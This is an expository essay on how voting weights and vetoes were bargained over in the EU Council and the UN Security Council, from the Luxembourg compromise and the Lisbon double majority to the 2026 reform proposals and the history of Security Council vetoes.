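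China accepted some limits that make its position more acceptable to other members. It cannot block a loan or the admission of a sovereign state on its own, and no president can serve more than ten years. On balance, China took a broader veto than the United States has in the World Bank today, but a smaller share of the votes than the United States had there at the start. To make the promise of diluting China's vote credible, the founders could have let a simple majority issue a fixed number of extra shares to new members, without giving China the right to buy any in proportion to its holding. Issuing about 30,000 shares beyond the present limit would have ended the veto.

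## Balancing large and small members: the EU Council

No member dominates the European Union as the United States dominated the early IMF. Germany, the largest, has under a fifth of the Union's people. The main difficulty is fitting a few large states and many small ones into one body that makes law for all. In the Council of the EU, a minister from each of the 27 governments votes on proposals that mostly come from the European Commission, the Union's executive. Governments have rewritten the voting rule several times since 1958, and states that expected to lose from a change have usually received something in return.

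### The Luxembourg compromise: a veto outside the treaty

The founding treaty of 1957 required unanimity on many important questions until 1 January 1966. After that date, a majority could decide matters such as grain prices and trade agreements, using the weights that left Luxembourg without influence. According to CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, France feared that the others would combine to undo the common farm policy, which it had struggled to persuade them to accept. In July 1965 President Charles de Gaulle used a dispute over farm finance as a reason to withdraw the French representative, and France boycotted the Council for six months.

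France wanted a guarantee that no majority could override a state's vital interests. The other five governments refused to amend the treaty and kept meeting without France. In *Spanning the River*, Van Middelaar (2008) shows how French politics weakened de Gaulle's bargaining position. Farmers, about a fifth of the electorate, feared for their European subsidies, and de Gaulle won only 44 percent in the first round of the December presidential election.

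The compromise of January 1966 committed ministers to seek a solution that all could accept, "within a reasonable time", whenever very important interests were at stake. France recorded its view that talks must then continue until everyone agreed. The six governments noted that they disagreed about what should happen if no agreement was reached, and resumed work. The other five governments could tell their parliaments that the treaty was intact, and de Gaulle told his government that France would remain sovereign. As late as 1982, a British minister told Parliament that the compromise was "not a legal document" (Hansard, 1982).

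It still worked as a veto. The other members gave way the first time France invoked it, and soon began invoking it themselves. Van Middelaar puts the number of formal invocations at perhaps ten in fifteen years, but the threat was enough to stop ministers voting even on minor matters. They voted between six and ten times from 1966 to 1974, and hundreds of Commission proposals never reached a decision. The text did not define a vital interest or name anyone to judge whether one was at stake. Belgium's foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, had proposed a limit of three rounds of negotiation, but France rejected it.

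France's five partners had their own reason to tolerate the veto. Couve de Murville, the French foreign minister, asked who would face the revolt of German farmers if a majority set the price of grain against Germany's will. The Community could not force a government to comply, and in Maggi and Morelli's model unanimity is the better rule under that condition.

The veto weakened when states began to use it as leverage on unrelated questions. In 1982 Britain, unhappy about the budget, tried to block farm prices it had already accepted. Most other members, now including France, held that a vital interest had to concern the matter under discussion, and outvoted Britain. The number of votes rose to about 90 between 1980 and 1984. The Single European Act then extended majority voting from 1987. Ministers still settle most questions by consensus, but a minister who holds out now risks losing a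 vote.

### Nice: parity for France, a bonus for Spain and Poland

In December 2000 governments met at Nice to set new voting weights for a Union that expected a dozen new members, most of them small. Germany, France, Italy and Britain got 29 votes each, although Germany had about 82 million people and France about 59 million. Spain and Poland, with about 40 million people each, got 27 each. By 2014, when the Union had 28 members, a decision needed 260 of 352 votes, according to *Weighting of votes in the Council*.

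France had insisted on keeping as many votes as Germany, as it had since 1958. In return, Germany got more seats than France in the European Parliament and a population check, which let any state ask for proof that a majority represented 62 percent of the Union's people. The large states agreed to give up their second member of the Commission. Spain was giving one up too, and used this to claim nearly as many votes as they had. Small states kept a requirement that at least half the members agree. Belgium, which had always had as many votes as the Netherlands, resisted getting 12 when the Dutch got 13. As consolation, it got an agreement to hold the Union's summits in Brussels.

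Spain and Poland did best. Poland's 27 votes also made it the core of a useful bloc with the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia. *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster*, from the campaign group Transport & Environment, puts the four countries' combined votes at nearly two thirds of the number needed to block a decision.

### Lisbon: counting states and people separately

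The Lisbon Treaty, signed in 2007, replaced the negotiated weights with a double majority. A Commission proposal passes if at least 55 percent of the members vote for it and those members have at least 65 percent of the Union's population. With 27 members, the first test requires at least 15 states.

The table shows how the change affected a few members. The Nice shares exclude Britain's votes so that every column covers the present 27 members. The population figures are from early 2025.

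| | Share of Nice votes | Share of population | Share under a square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 9.0% | 18.6% | 10.0% |
| France | 9.0% | 15.2% | 9.0% |
| Spain | 8.4% | 10.9% | 7.6% |
| Poland | 8.4% | 8.1% | 6.6% |
| Netherlands | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Czechia | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Malta | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

*Size does matter* (2014), a briefing by the consultancy FleishmanHillard, concluded that Germany's voting weight would nearly double, while those of Malta and Luxembourg would fall almost to zero. But this comparison uses only population. In the count of states, Malta has one vote in 27, or 3.7 percent, which is four times its share under Nice. Medium-sized states such as Czechia lost more clearly, because their populations are too small to carry much weight and they have the same single vote as Malta in the count of states.

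Poland's own share barely moved, but it lost its near-equality with Germany, which now counts for 2.3 times as much in the population test. Spain and Poland had blocked the double majority in December 2003, during negotiations on a European constitution. Spain gave way after a change of government in 2004, and the negotiators raised the two thresholds from a proposed 50 and 60 percent to 55 and 65 percent. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution the next year, which gave Poland another chance to object when talks on a replacement began.

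### Why three large states cannot block

To block a proposal by population, at least four states representing more than 35 percent of the Union's people must oppose it. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* explains that the population test no longer matters if fewer than four states are opposed.

If Germany, France and Italy vote against a new law and the other 24 states vote for it, the law passes. The three opponents have about 84, 69 and 59 million people, or 47 percent of the Union's 450 million, so the states in favor represent only 53 percent, well short of the usual 65 percent threshold.

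| Voting against | States against | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and Italy | 3 | 47% | Passes |
| Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 4 | 47% | Fails |
| Germany, France, Luxembourg and Malta | 4 | 34% | Passes |
| The 13 smallest states | 13 | 10% | Fails |

Small states wanted this rule because three large states could otherwise block a proposal on their own. The large states now need a fourth, which can ask for something in return. The protection is weak because even Malta, with 0.6 million people, can be the fourth state. Malta would only have to abstain, since an abstention counts as a vote against, unlike in the Security Council.

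When a proposal does not come from the Commission or the Union's foreign policy chief, the threshold is instead 72 percent of the states, or 20 of 27. When only some members take part, as on euro matters, a blocking group needs at least one more state than the smallest number that together contain more than 35 percent of the participating population. A body whose membership may change could use this blocking rule, because the minimum adjusts automatically.

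### The square root of population

In 2007, Poland instead proposed Penrose's square-root rule, which would give citizens of large and small countries the same chance of affecting a decision.

Suppose each government votes as most of its citizens wish. A citizen then decides the outcome only if her vote tips the national majority and her country's vote tips the Council. If everyone else at home votes by tossing a coin, her vote matters when the others split evenly. With 4 other voters the chance of this is 6/16, or 37.5 percent. With 16 it is 12,870/65,536, or 19.6 percent. Four times as many voters roughly halve the chance. For a large number n of other voters, it is close to √(2/πn), which gives

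citizen's influence ≈ √(2/πn) × her country's voting power in the Council

This product is equal in every country only if each country's voting power is proportional to the square root of its population. Germany has 2.3 times as many people as Poland, so it should have about 1.5 times the voting power.

Weights alone do not guarantee this, because power also depends on the threshold. Two academics in Kraków, Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, showed that power follows the weights closely if the threshold is

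q = ½ (1 + √(sum of the squared weights))

where each weight is a share of the total. For the present 27 members this comes to 61.6 percent. The resulting system would need a single count and no special rule for blocking.

The formula, which the Polish government presented as a neutral way to treat Europeans equally, also suited Poland. Poland's share of the votes would have been smaller than its share of the population, but Germany's would have shrunk much more, giving Germany 1.5 times as many votes as Poland instead of 2.3 times as many. Jarosław Kaczyński, the prime minister, made the motive plainer by arguing that Poland would have had 66 million people without the Second World War.

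Only the Czech government gave the proposal any support. The others had already signed the double majority once, in the failed constitution, and feared that changing it would reopen the rest of the deal. A rule requiring "most states and most people" was also easier to explain to voters than a square-root formula. Germany stood to lose most from the change and also chaired the negotiations. Chancellor Angela Merkel threatened to start the treaty conference without Poland, although the treaty would still have needed Polish ratification.

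The objection in principle is that people don't vote like independent coin tosses. People in one country share news, interests and a government, so their opinions tend to move together. Suppose that nobody can predict which way a country will lean, and that every split of its votes is equally likely. The chance of an even split is then 1/5 with 4 other voters and 1/17 with 16. In large electorates it is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, rather than to its square root. Equal influence for citizens would then require each country's voting power to be proportional to its population, as Germany would prefer.

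Petróczy reviews several studies of this problem. Beisbart and Bovens found that square-root weights do best when citizens' interests within a country are unrelated. If those interests coincide perfectly, maximising total welfare requires proportional weights, while giving citizens equal expected welfare requires equal weights. Kurz and colleagues found that realistic differences between countries restore proportional weighting. Supporters of the square root can still point to Koriyama and colleagues, who give a general welfare argument for weights that rise with population but less than proportionally. That argument does not single out the square root, however, and the double majority also provides a compromise between equality and proportionality, though a cruder one.

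### Delay and an end date as the price of consent

Poland accepted the double majority in exchange for a delay. Governments postponed the new rule until 1 November 2014, at Poland's request according to Europa.ba. From then until 31 March 2017, any member could ask for a particular decision to be voted on under the old Nice rules (Poptcheva and Devaney 2014, European Parliamentary Research Service). Poland thus kept access to its favourable weights for almost ten years after agreeing to give them up.

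The right then ended as planned. The treaty set the expiry date and made the double majority the default from then on. Keeping the old weights longer would have required a treaty amendment, and therefore the consent of the states that gained from their removal, so Poland could not preserve its position by refusing to negotiate. Each year of delay also made the loss easier to defend at home, since a different government would probably be in office when it took effect.

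Poland also obtained a permanent right to delay decisions. This right originated in a 1994 dispute, when Austria, Finland and Sweden were about to join. More members meant more total votes, so Britain and Spain would need more partners to block anything, and they threatened to hold up the enlargement. At a meeting in Ioannina, Greece, ministers raised the blocking minority but promised to keep negotiating for a reasonable time if opponents had enough votes to block under the old rule. Van Middelaar sees a resemblance to the Luxembourg compromise, though the dispute was now about how large a majority had to be, not whether a majority could decide.

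The Lisbon version lets a group that is too small to block demand more discussion. Until March 2017 the group needed three quarters of either the population or the number of states required for a blocking minority, and since then it has needed 55 percent, according to CVCE. That is now eight states, or 19.25 percent of the Union's population. Germany can reach the population threshold with one partner the size of Croatia, while Poland and Spain together fall just short, so the device that Poland demanded is easier for Germany to use. A simple majority can end the delay, Transport & Environment notes, which makes the device much weaker than the open-ended promise of 1966.

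### The questions that still need unanimity

Ministers adopt about 80 percent of EU legislation by the double majority. Taxation, most foreign policy, sanctions, the long-term budget and the admission of new members still require unanimity. In December 2023 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, single-handedly blocked a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine, then dropped his veto seven weeks later. Orbán has since left office, but European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026), citing Politico, reports that France, Germany and the Netherlands worry that future members might do the same.

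The other governments found ways around Hungary. The freeze on some €210 billion of Russian central bank assets depended on sanctions that all members had to renew every six months. In December 2025 the Council moved the freeze to Article 122, a treaty provision for economic emergencies that needs only a qualified majority, outvoting Hungary and Slovakia. The governments also approved a €90 billion loan to Ukraine through "enhanced cooperation", which lets a group of members go ahead without the rest, as Agence Europe's *Maroš Šefčovič advocates acting without changing European Treaties* recounts. These methods are quick, but the use of Article 122 also shows that a veto may give a state little protection if a majority can move the question to a provision that does not require unanimity.

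The treaties contain a more regular route, the passerelle clauses, which allow governments to move a subject from unanimity to majority voting without rewriting the treaty. The general clause, in Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union, also requires the European Parliament's consent, and any national parliament can stop the change. Duff (2026), in *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union*, reports the Commission's observation that governments can trigger the clause only by unanimity, which is the basic difficulty. Duff doubts that the Commission's preferred remedies, such as more use of abstention, will prevent deadlock in a larger Union.

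### The small states' case and the case against it

Only unanimity gives Malta as much power to block decisions as Germany has. Under the double majority, Malta can seldom block one unless larger states also object. Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and Cyprus have built parts of their economies on tax rules that bigger neighbours dislike, and neutral countries such as Austria and Ireland fear foreign policy commitments that their voters would reject. Small states also have weaker alternatives if they lose a foreign policy vote, and the possibility of a veto makes larger governments consult them early. Larger members have supported the veto too. Van Middelaar notes that around 1980 none of the nine governments then in the Community wanted to outvote a state on its very important interests.

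One argument against national vetoes is that unanimity becomes harder to reach as membership grows. If each government independently had a 2 percent chance of finding a proposal unacceptable, six members would all agree 89 percent of the time, 27 members 58 percent, and 35 members 49 percent. The European Commission (2026) likewise warns that a larger Union will find unanimity even harder to reach. Outsiders can also misuse a veto by winning over just one government. Blockmans, in *A wider European Union must also be a deeper one*, asks how a larger Union could act decisively when foreign powers can exploit its divisions.

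A small state is also subject to the vetoes of the 26 other members. Estonia can block sanctions it considers too harsh, but it is much more likely to want tough sanctions that another member blocks. For such a country, majority voting on sanctions may be worth more than its own veto. The veto is worth more on taxation, where a small state usually wants to keep its national policy and gains little from a common one. The case for majority voting is therefore strongest where inaction hurts small members as much as large ones.

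### The 2026 proposals

The Commission followed roughly this division in a plan it published on 6 October 2026, which Albanian Daily News summarises in *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union, Proposing Major Changes to Decision-Making* (2026). The Commission wants to use passerelle clauses for sanctions, foreign policy, human rights and measures against tax fraud. It would let a majority approve some intermediate steps in membership talks, such as opening groups of negotiating chapters, but would still require unanimity to admit a state at the end.

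The change to membership talks may be the easiest to make. BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?* points out that the treaties do not require unanimity at these stages, and that governments wrote it into the negotiating framework for each candidate. A report by the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna, *Evropska komisija će predložiti temeljitu reformu odlučivanja uoči budućeg proširenja EU* (2026), says that about 150 steps now need unanimous agreement and that one option under discussion was to combine them into about 70. Even then, a neighbour with a grievance would have many chances to block a candidate.

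The Commission points to the Ioannina mechanism and an "emergency brake" to reassure states that would lose a veto. The brake has existed in foreign policy since the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997. A minister who declares a vital national reason can stop a majority vote, and the Council can then refer the matter to the heads of government, who decide by unanimity. A state can still block a decision, but it has to give its reasons and its leader has to defend them, neither of which the 1966 compromise required.

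Governments have shown little readiness to agree. Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) reports that eleven governments called for an end to these vetoes in September, well short of the 27 that a passerelle needs. Diplomats also told Euronews that governments were unlikely to accept the Commission's plan (*EU Commission throws down the gauntlet on reforming the bloc*, 2026). The heads of government adopted conclusions on enlargement and reform on 15 October, but The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026) found no shift of approach in them.

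Rules for new members are more likely to be adopted. Future accession treaties could contain a 15-year safeguard allowing the Union to suspend a new member's Council votes for serious breaches of the Union's values. An earlier draft considered temporary limits on new members' vetoes, according to Federalna's *Reforma odlučivanja u EU mogla bi smanjiti blokade* (2026). Existing members can ask for such terms because a candidate needs the consent of every one of them to join. Once it has joined, it could veto any treaty amendment that took away its votes, so they have to set the terms before it joins.

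## Granting a veto and trying to limit it: the UN Security Council

The UN Charter gives each of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) a veto. Any of them can stop the Council from imposing sanctions that bind every UN member or authorising the use of force. The Charter sets no end date for the veto, and any amendment needs the consent of all five. France's veto in the European Community, by contrast, rested on a practice outside the treaty, and France lost most of it when the other governments stopped honouring that practice.

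### The rule and the bargain behind it

Article 27 of the Charter gives each of the Council's 15 members one vote. Any nine votes settle a procedural matter, such as adding an item to the agenda. Every other decision needs nine votes and no vote against it by a permanent member. A member that is a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on its peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but may vote on sanctions or military action under Chapter VII.

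The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on this rule, which became known as the Yalta formula, at Yalta in February 1945. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, sets out their reasons. A veto for only five states looked like an improvement on the League of Nations' unanimity rule. The League had also suffered from the absence of the United States. The great powers also wanted to be able to refuse enforcement because it might involve their own troops.

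Later that year, smaller states attacked the formula at the San Francisco conference, which wrote the Charter. They argued that it violated the sovereign equality of states, and that naming the permanent members in the Charter would stop the organisation from adapting as power shifted. Some would have accepted a veto over the use of force but opposed extending it to the peaceful settlement of disputes, which did not require the great powers to send troops.

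The conference's four sponsors, China and the three Yalta powers, replied in a joint statement. They said that the permanent members could not be expected to accept a duty to act in so serious a matter because of a decision "in which they had not concurred". They also claimed a veto over whether a matter was procedural, which prevented other members from avoiding the veto by classing a matter as procedural. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up his copy of the Charter after telling the objectors that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter.

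The small states yielded because they believed him. Their alternative was no organisation at all, or one without the strongest powers, which the League had shown to be ineffective. In 2026, Colombia's delegate described the veto as the compromise his country had to accept to get the organisation. The objectors did obtain a promise that members would consider reviewing the Charter after ten years.

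### Who has used the veto

Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments from 1946 to the end of 2025. When two permanent members vote against the same draft, that counts as two vetoes.

| Permanent member | Vetoes | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 155 | Many early vetoes on new members; since 2011, mainly Syria and Ukraine |
| United States | 94 | None before 1970; most often to protect Israel |
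| United Kingdom | 30 | Mainly southern Africa; none since 1989 |
| China | 21 | 15 since 2007, all cast together with Russia |
| France | 18 | None since 1989 |

The other two vetoes, both on choosing a Secretary-General, took place in private meetings whose records did not name the state responsible.

A state's use of the veto depends heavily on whether it has allies in the majority. Until the mid-1960s Western governments could usually count on the support of most UN members, and the United States never needed a veto. The Soviet Union, which feared being outnumbered further, used its veto to keep applicants out. SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) attributes 51 of the 60 vetoes on membership to Moscow. After decolonisation changed the majority, the United States began to use the veto more often than the Soviet Union. It joined Britain and France in blocking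 ten draft resolutions on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981.

From 1990 to 2014 the permanent members cast 36 vetoes, or about 1.4 a year. From 2015 to 2024 they cast 47, or 4.7 a year, close to the Cold War average of about five. In 2024 they blocked seven drafts, the most since 1986. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) lists 58 draft resolutions blocked between 2000 and September 2025. Of these, 19 concerned Israel and the Palestinians or the wider Middle East, and 18 concerned Syria.

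China and Russia cast at least four vetoes in 2026. On 7 April they blocked a draft on the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's ambassador had called the draft an attempt to punish the victim, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026). On 17 September they blocked an American draft that would have kept a panel of UN experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran for another year. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Lederer, 2026) reports that 11 members voted for it and two abstained.

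The September vote shows that a veto's effect depends on what happens if the Council makes no decision. The sanctions, which European governments had restored through the "snapback" procedure in 2025, stayed in force because ending them required a new decision. The experts' mandate needed renewal, so a veto was enough to end it. A permanent member that dislikes an existing measure can wait and veto its renewal if the measure has an expiry date, but otherwise needs its rivals' consent to end it.

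### The veto that nobody casts

A permanent member often gets its way without voting. Diplomats speak of a "pocket veto" when sponsors weaken or abandon a draft because they expect it to fail. These cases seldom leave a written record, since the Council normally publishes a draft only if its sponsors think it has a chance of passing. Security Council Report lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the cases in which an open or implied veto threat prevented meaningful action against atrocities. It proposes that an independent institute document such threats by asking Council members who made them, how they were worded, and what happened to the draft.

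Veto counts can therefore mislead in both directions. A year may have few vetoes because the great powers agree or because nobody thought it worth trying, and many because sponsors forced votes they knew they would lose. Russia complains that Western governments table unacceptable drafts to put their opponents in a bad light. Russian diplomats also argue that the threat of a veto is useful because it makes sponsors negotiate, and that the Council still adopts most of its resolutions. This argument has some merit, but a threat that improves one text can empty another of content, and the public record rarely allows an outsider to tell which happened.

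The threat of a veto loses force when a state can act without the Council, as Voeten's model of Council bargaining predicts. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without asking for authorisation, because its members expected a Russian veto and possibly a Chinese one.

Abolishing the formal veto would still leave Council members other ways to block decisions. Russia complains that Western states have a "hidden veto", because they hold enough seats to deny a draft the nine votes it needs. India points out that the Council's press statements and sanctions committees work by consensus, so even an elected member can obstruct them.

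### Does the veto prevent war between great powers?

Defenders of the veto argue that an organisation which tried to coerce a great power would either start a war with it or drive it out. In the April 2026 negotiations China called the veto a safety valve, and Russia doubted that the UN could have survived a decade of the Cold War without it.

The League's history gives some support to the case for a great-power veto. In 1933 its Assembly adopted a report condemning Japan's seizure of Manchuria. Japan could not block the report, because the rules excluded the votes of parties to a dispute, and it left the League. The UN has kept all five of its leading powers for eighty years. The Korean War also supports the case for the veto. In 1950 the Council backed the defence of South Korea while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. Within months, American troops under the UN flag were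 fighting troops from communist China, whose government then had no UN seat and so no veto.

None of this isolates the effect of the voting rule. Nuclear weapons gave the United States and the Soviet Union a stronger reason to avoid war than any Council procedure did. The Korean war had already begun, and China intervened because an army was approaching its border. The veto also does not stop a permanent member from starting a war. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and vetoed the draft resolution deploring the invasion. American and Israeli strikes began the present war in Iran in February 2026. At most, the veto prevents wars that a majority of the Council would otherwise have authorised against the will of a great power.

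The harm from vetoes is easier to see, though also hard to measure. Russia has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria since 2011, ten of them together with China. By August 2015 the war had killed more than 250,000 people. Nobody knows how many a resolution would have saved, because the Council has no troops of its own and governments often lack the will to send theirs. Russia and China defend their vetoes by pointing to Libya, where no permanent member vetoed the 2011 resolution that authorised force. Russia blames the intervention for the collapse of the Libyan state and for disorder across much of Africa.

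This defence of the veto is strongest where the Council might use force against a permanent member or a close ally. It is much weaker for aid deliveries, the admission of new members and the mandates of expert panels, because a great power is unlikely to go to war over losing such a vote. The permanent members have used the veto on all three. Limiting the veto to coercive measures would keep most of the protection that the sponsors asked for in 1945, but they insisted on a broader veto, and their successors would have to agree to narrow it.

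### Changing the Charter

Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of UN members (129 of 193), including all five permanent members. Any permanent member can therefore block an amendment by not ratifying it, even if the other 192 members support it.

The procedure has worked when the veto was not at stake. In 1963 the Assembly voted to raise the number of elected seats on the Council, which carry no veto, from six to ten. Of the permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour, but all five had ratified the change by 1965.

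Article 109, the promised second route, allows a conference to review the whole Charter. If none had met by 1955, the question of calling one would automatically go on the Assembly's agenda that year. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members could then have called a conference, with no veto. The Assembly decided in 1955 that a conference should meet at an appropriate time and set up a committee to consider when. No conference has ever met, which makes Article 109 a very weak review clause. The states that had hoped for a conference in 1945 lost less than they might have thought, because every permanent member would still have had to ratify any changes it recommended.

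Abolishing the veto has wide support but almost no chance of success. The African states, the L.69 group of developing countries and Uniting for Consensus (which includes Italy, Pakistan, South Korea and Mexico) all oppose the veto in principle. Most of them concede that the five permanent members will not ratify abolition. An old objection to abolition is also that the strongest states would ignore a Council that could outvote them.

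Negotiators have therefore considered narrower limits. The *Revised Co-Chairs' Elements Paper on Convergences and Divergences*, which the chairs of the reform talks circulated in July 2025, lists three such limits.

- The Assembly could overrule a veto by a large majority.
- The veto could apply only to enforcement under Chapter VII.
- In a Council with more veto holders, it could take more than one negative vote from them to block a decision.

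A two-veto rule would affect today's five permanent members very unequally. Britain and France no longer use the veto, so the United States usually vetoes alone. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) records that both American vetoes on Gaza in 2025 defeated drafts which the other 14 members supported. Under a two-veto rule, those drafts would have passed. Both of the 2026 vetoes would have held, because China and Russia acted together. Russia alone vetoed eight of the 18 drafts on Syria, but China might have joined in if its veto had been needed. A rule that looks neutral would therefore constrain the United States most, which gives Washington a reason to refuse it.

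### New permanent seats, with or without a veto

Most of the argument since the 1990s has been about enlargement. UN members broadly agree that the Council should grow to between 21 and 27 seats, but disagree about whether any new seats should be permanent and whether new permanent members should have a veto. The United Nations' *General Assembly*, an automatic transcript of the negotiating session of 14 April 2026, records the speakers' positions.

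| Group or state | The existing veto | New seats |
|---|---|---|
| African Group | Opposed in principle | Permanent seats with a veto from the start, for as long as the veto exists |
| Group of Four (Brazil, Germany, India, Japan) | Open to limits | Permanent seats whose holders would not use a veto before a review after 15 years |
| Uniting for Consensus | Abolish or restrict it | More elected seats, no new permanent ones |
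| Nordic countries | Restrict it | Both kinds of seat, with concern about more vetoes |
| France | Voluntary suspension in atrocity cases | New permanent members may legitimately ask for a veto |
| China and Russia | Keep it | Any reform must leave the veto intact |

The African states treat the veto as a matter of justice. Sierra Leone, speaking for them, said that a seat without one would be "permanent in name but unequal in practice". They also reject any transitional period. The co-chairs sent the African states' long-awaited model to all members a week before the session.

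The Group of Four, whose members all want permanent seats, presents its 15-year deferral of the veto as a concession. New permanent members would have the same rights as existing ones in principle, but would not use the veto until UN members had decided on it at the review. If the review ends without a decision, the new members go on waiting, so an existing permanent member that prefers this outcome only has to prevent agreement. African governments have good reason to suspect that this temporary inequality would last. A drafter who meant the deferral seriously would specify what happens if the 15 years end without a decision.

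India belongs to the Group of Four but also told the session that its views matched the African model. It argued that enlarging only the elected category had strengthened the veto holders, because the ratio of permanent to elected seats went from 5:6 to 5:10. The figures do little to support this, since the five's combined share of voting power fell from about 90 to 83 percent by the Banzhaf count. India's claim that each of the five can still block everything, however many elected members sit with them, is better supported.

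Pakistan, India's rival and an opponent of an Indian permanent seat, drew the opposite conclusion. Its delegate said of proposals for more vetoes that "the problem cannot be the solution". Pakistan would add only elected members and raise the number of votes that a resolution needs. In a Council of 26, keeping today's ratio would mean 16 votes, and Pakistan could accept 17 or 18. When the five permanent members agree, they now need only four other votes, but under a 16-vote threshold they would need 11, and their combined Banzhaf share would fall to about 57 percent. Pakistan also wants resolutions on a region to require the agreement of all Council members from that region.

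This would weaken the permanent members' power to act together without reducing each one's power to block. Pakistan replies that vetoing against 20 or more other governments would do more political damage to the state casting the veto. The American vetoes of 2025 against all 14 other members suggest that a determined government will accept that damage. The regional proposal would create new vetoes, and a state involved in a local war might hold one.

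The ambassador of Kuwait, who co-chairs the talks, has suggested a compromise. *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation* (AlBanai, 2026) describes six or seven new seats that would belong to regions. The Assembly would elect states to fill them for long terms, with up to two re-elections, and these states would have a veto while they served. The plan includes a review clause and would limit the Council to about 22 members. This would be the first veto that a state could lose in an election. But the Council could then have up to 12 veto holders at once, which Pakistan and the Nordic countries fear.

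The talks have not settled any of this. The United Nations' *Reform of the Security Council* lists six rounds of meetings between January and June 2026 and a revised co-chairs' paper sent out on 10 June. The 2025 version had already recorded agreement that support for limiting the veto was growing and that members should consider a review clause. It also repeated the working principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". That principle lets any large group delay agreement on an easy point to win concessions on a hard one. AlBanai conceded in March that members could not yet agree on a single model.

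### Promises of restraint

A permanent member can choose not to use its veto without any treaty change. In 2001 an international commission set up by Canada asked the five permanent members not to block intervention to protect civilians unless their vital interests were involved. Negotiators at the 2005 World Summit left veto restraint out of the final text, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and the United States.

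Two pledges followed in 2015, when the Council was failing to act on Syria. In one, France and Mexico proposed that the five permanent members collectively agree to suspend the veto in cases of mass atrocity. 107 states now support their declaration, but no other permanent member has joined. France has considered letting the Secretary-General identify such cases, perhaps at the request of fifty states from different regions.

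The second is a code of conduct from the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) Group of 27 small and medium-sized states. The code covers every state that might sit on the Council. Signatories promise not to vote against a "credible" draft aimed at ending or preventing genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Britain required the word "credible", perhaps to guard against drafts with a hidden political purpose. The code has 130 signatories, including Britain and France.

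Neither pledge has visibly changed a vote. Britain and France, the only permanent members to sign the code, had not cast a veto for a quarter of a century before it existed, and the three members that do cast vetoes did not sign. South Africa noted in April that vetoes had continued despite both pledges. The pledges may make it harder for Britain and France to start using the veto again, and they give critics a standard to cite.

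Each signatory judges for itself whether the facts amount to an atrocity and whether a draft resolution is credible, so a government that wants to protect an ally will deny one or the other. Under the Luxembourg compromise, too, each government judged for itself whether the condition for using it was met. Russia rejects the whole idea, arguing that talk of preventing atrocities can disguise an attempt to change a government.

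Some lawyers think that international law already limits how the permanent members may use the veto. Jennifer Trahan argues that a veto which shields atrocities is illegal. Sceptics reply that the governments at the 2005 summit carefully avoided creating a duty to act. Trahan also argues that the General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, and Slovenia's president called for such a request in September 2025. An opinion would not bind the Council, but a permanent member might find it awkward to ignore.

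### A debate after every veto

The Assembly has more room to act through its own procedures. Resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein led and the Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 April 2022, requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session on the same situation is already under way. The state that cast the veto gets first place on the speakers' list. It does not have to explain itself, but every vetoing member had done so by March 2026.

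Three of the five permanent members, France, Britain and the United States, were among the resolution's 83 co-sponsors. Security Council Report suggests several reasons. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier and had already vetoed a draft resolution on the invasion, so co-sponsoring was a way to draw attention to Russian obstruction. France and Britain gave up little, because neither had cast a veto since 1989, and France was under pressure because the other 26 EU members had all signed. Many American vetoes concern Israel, which the Assembly was already debating regularly. Each of the three expected the rule to embarrass Russia more than itself, and reformers who want a great power's signature may do well to wait until it has a similar expectation about a rival.

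The Assembly held 13 of these debates by the end of 2025. They have produced a public record of the reasons for vetoes, and elected Council members have used them to speak as a group, but they have not reduced the number of vetoes. India counted 24 vetoes on 20 drafts in the four years after the resolution. The debate of 1 October 2026 on the Iran panel was typical, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes it. China defended its vote by blaming the United States for leaving the 2015 nuclear deal, and the European Union regretted the loss of the panel. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that the procedure "cannot substitute" for action by the Council, and was to send the Council a summary of the debate.

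A 2025 resolution asks the president to add recommendations to such summaries. That might lead the Assembly to make decisions after some debates, though these could still only be recommendations.

### Taking the question to the Assembly

An older procedure, known as Uniting for Peace, comes from a resolution the Assembly adopted in November 1950, when the Council was deadlocked over Korea. If disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from doing its job, the Assembly can take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures, including the use of force in response to an attack. Any nine Council members can refer a matter to the Assembly, and no veto applies because the vote is procedural. A majority of the Assembly can also call an emergency session. The Assembly's recommendations need the support of two thirds of those voting.

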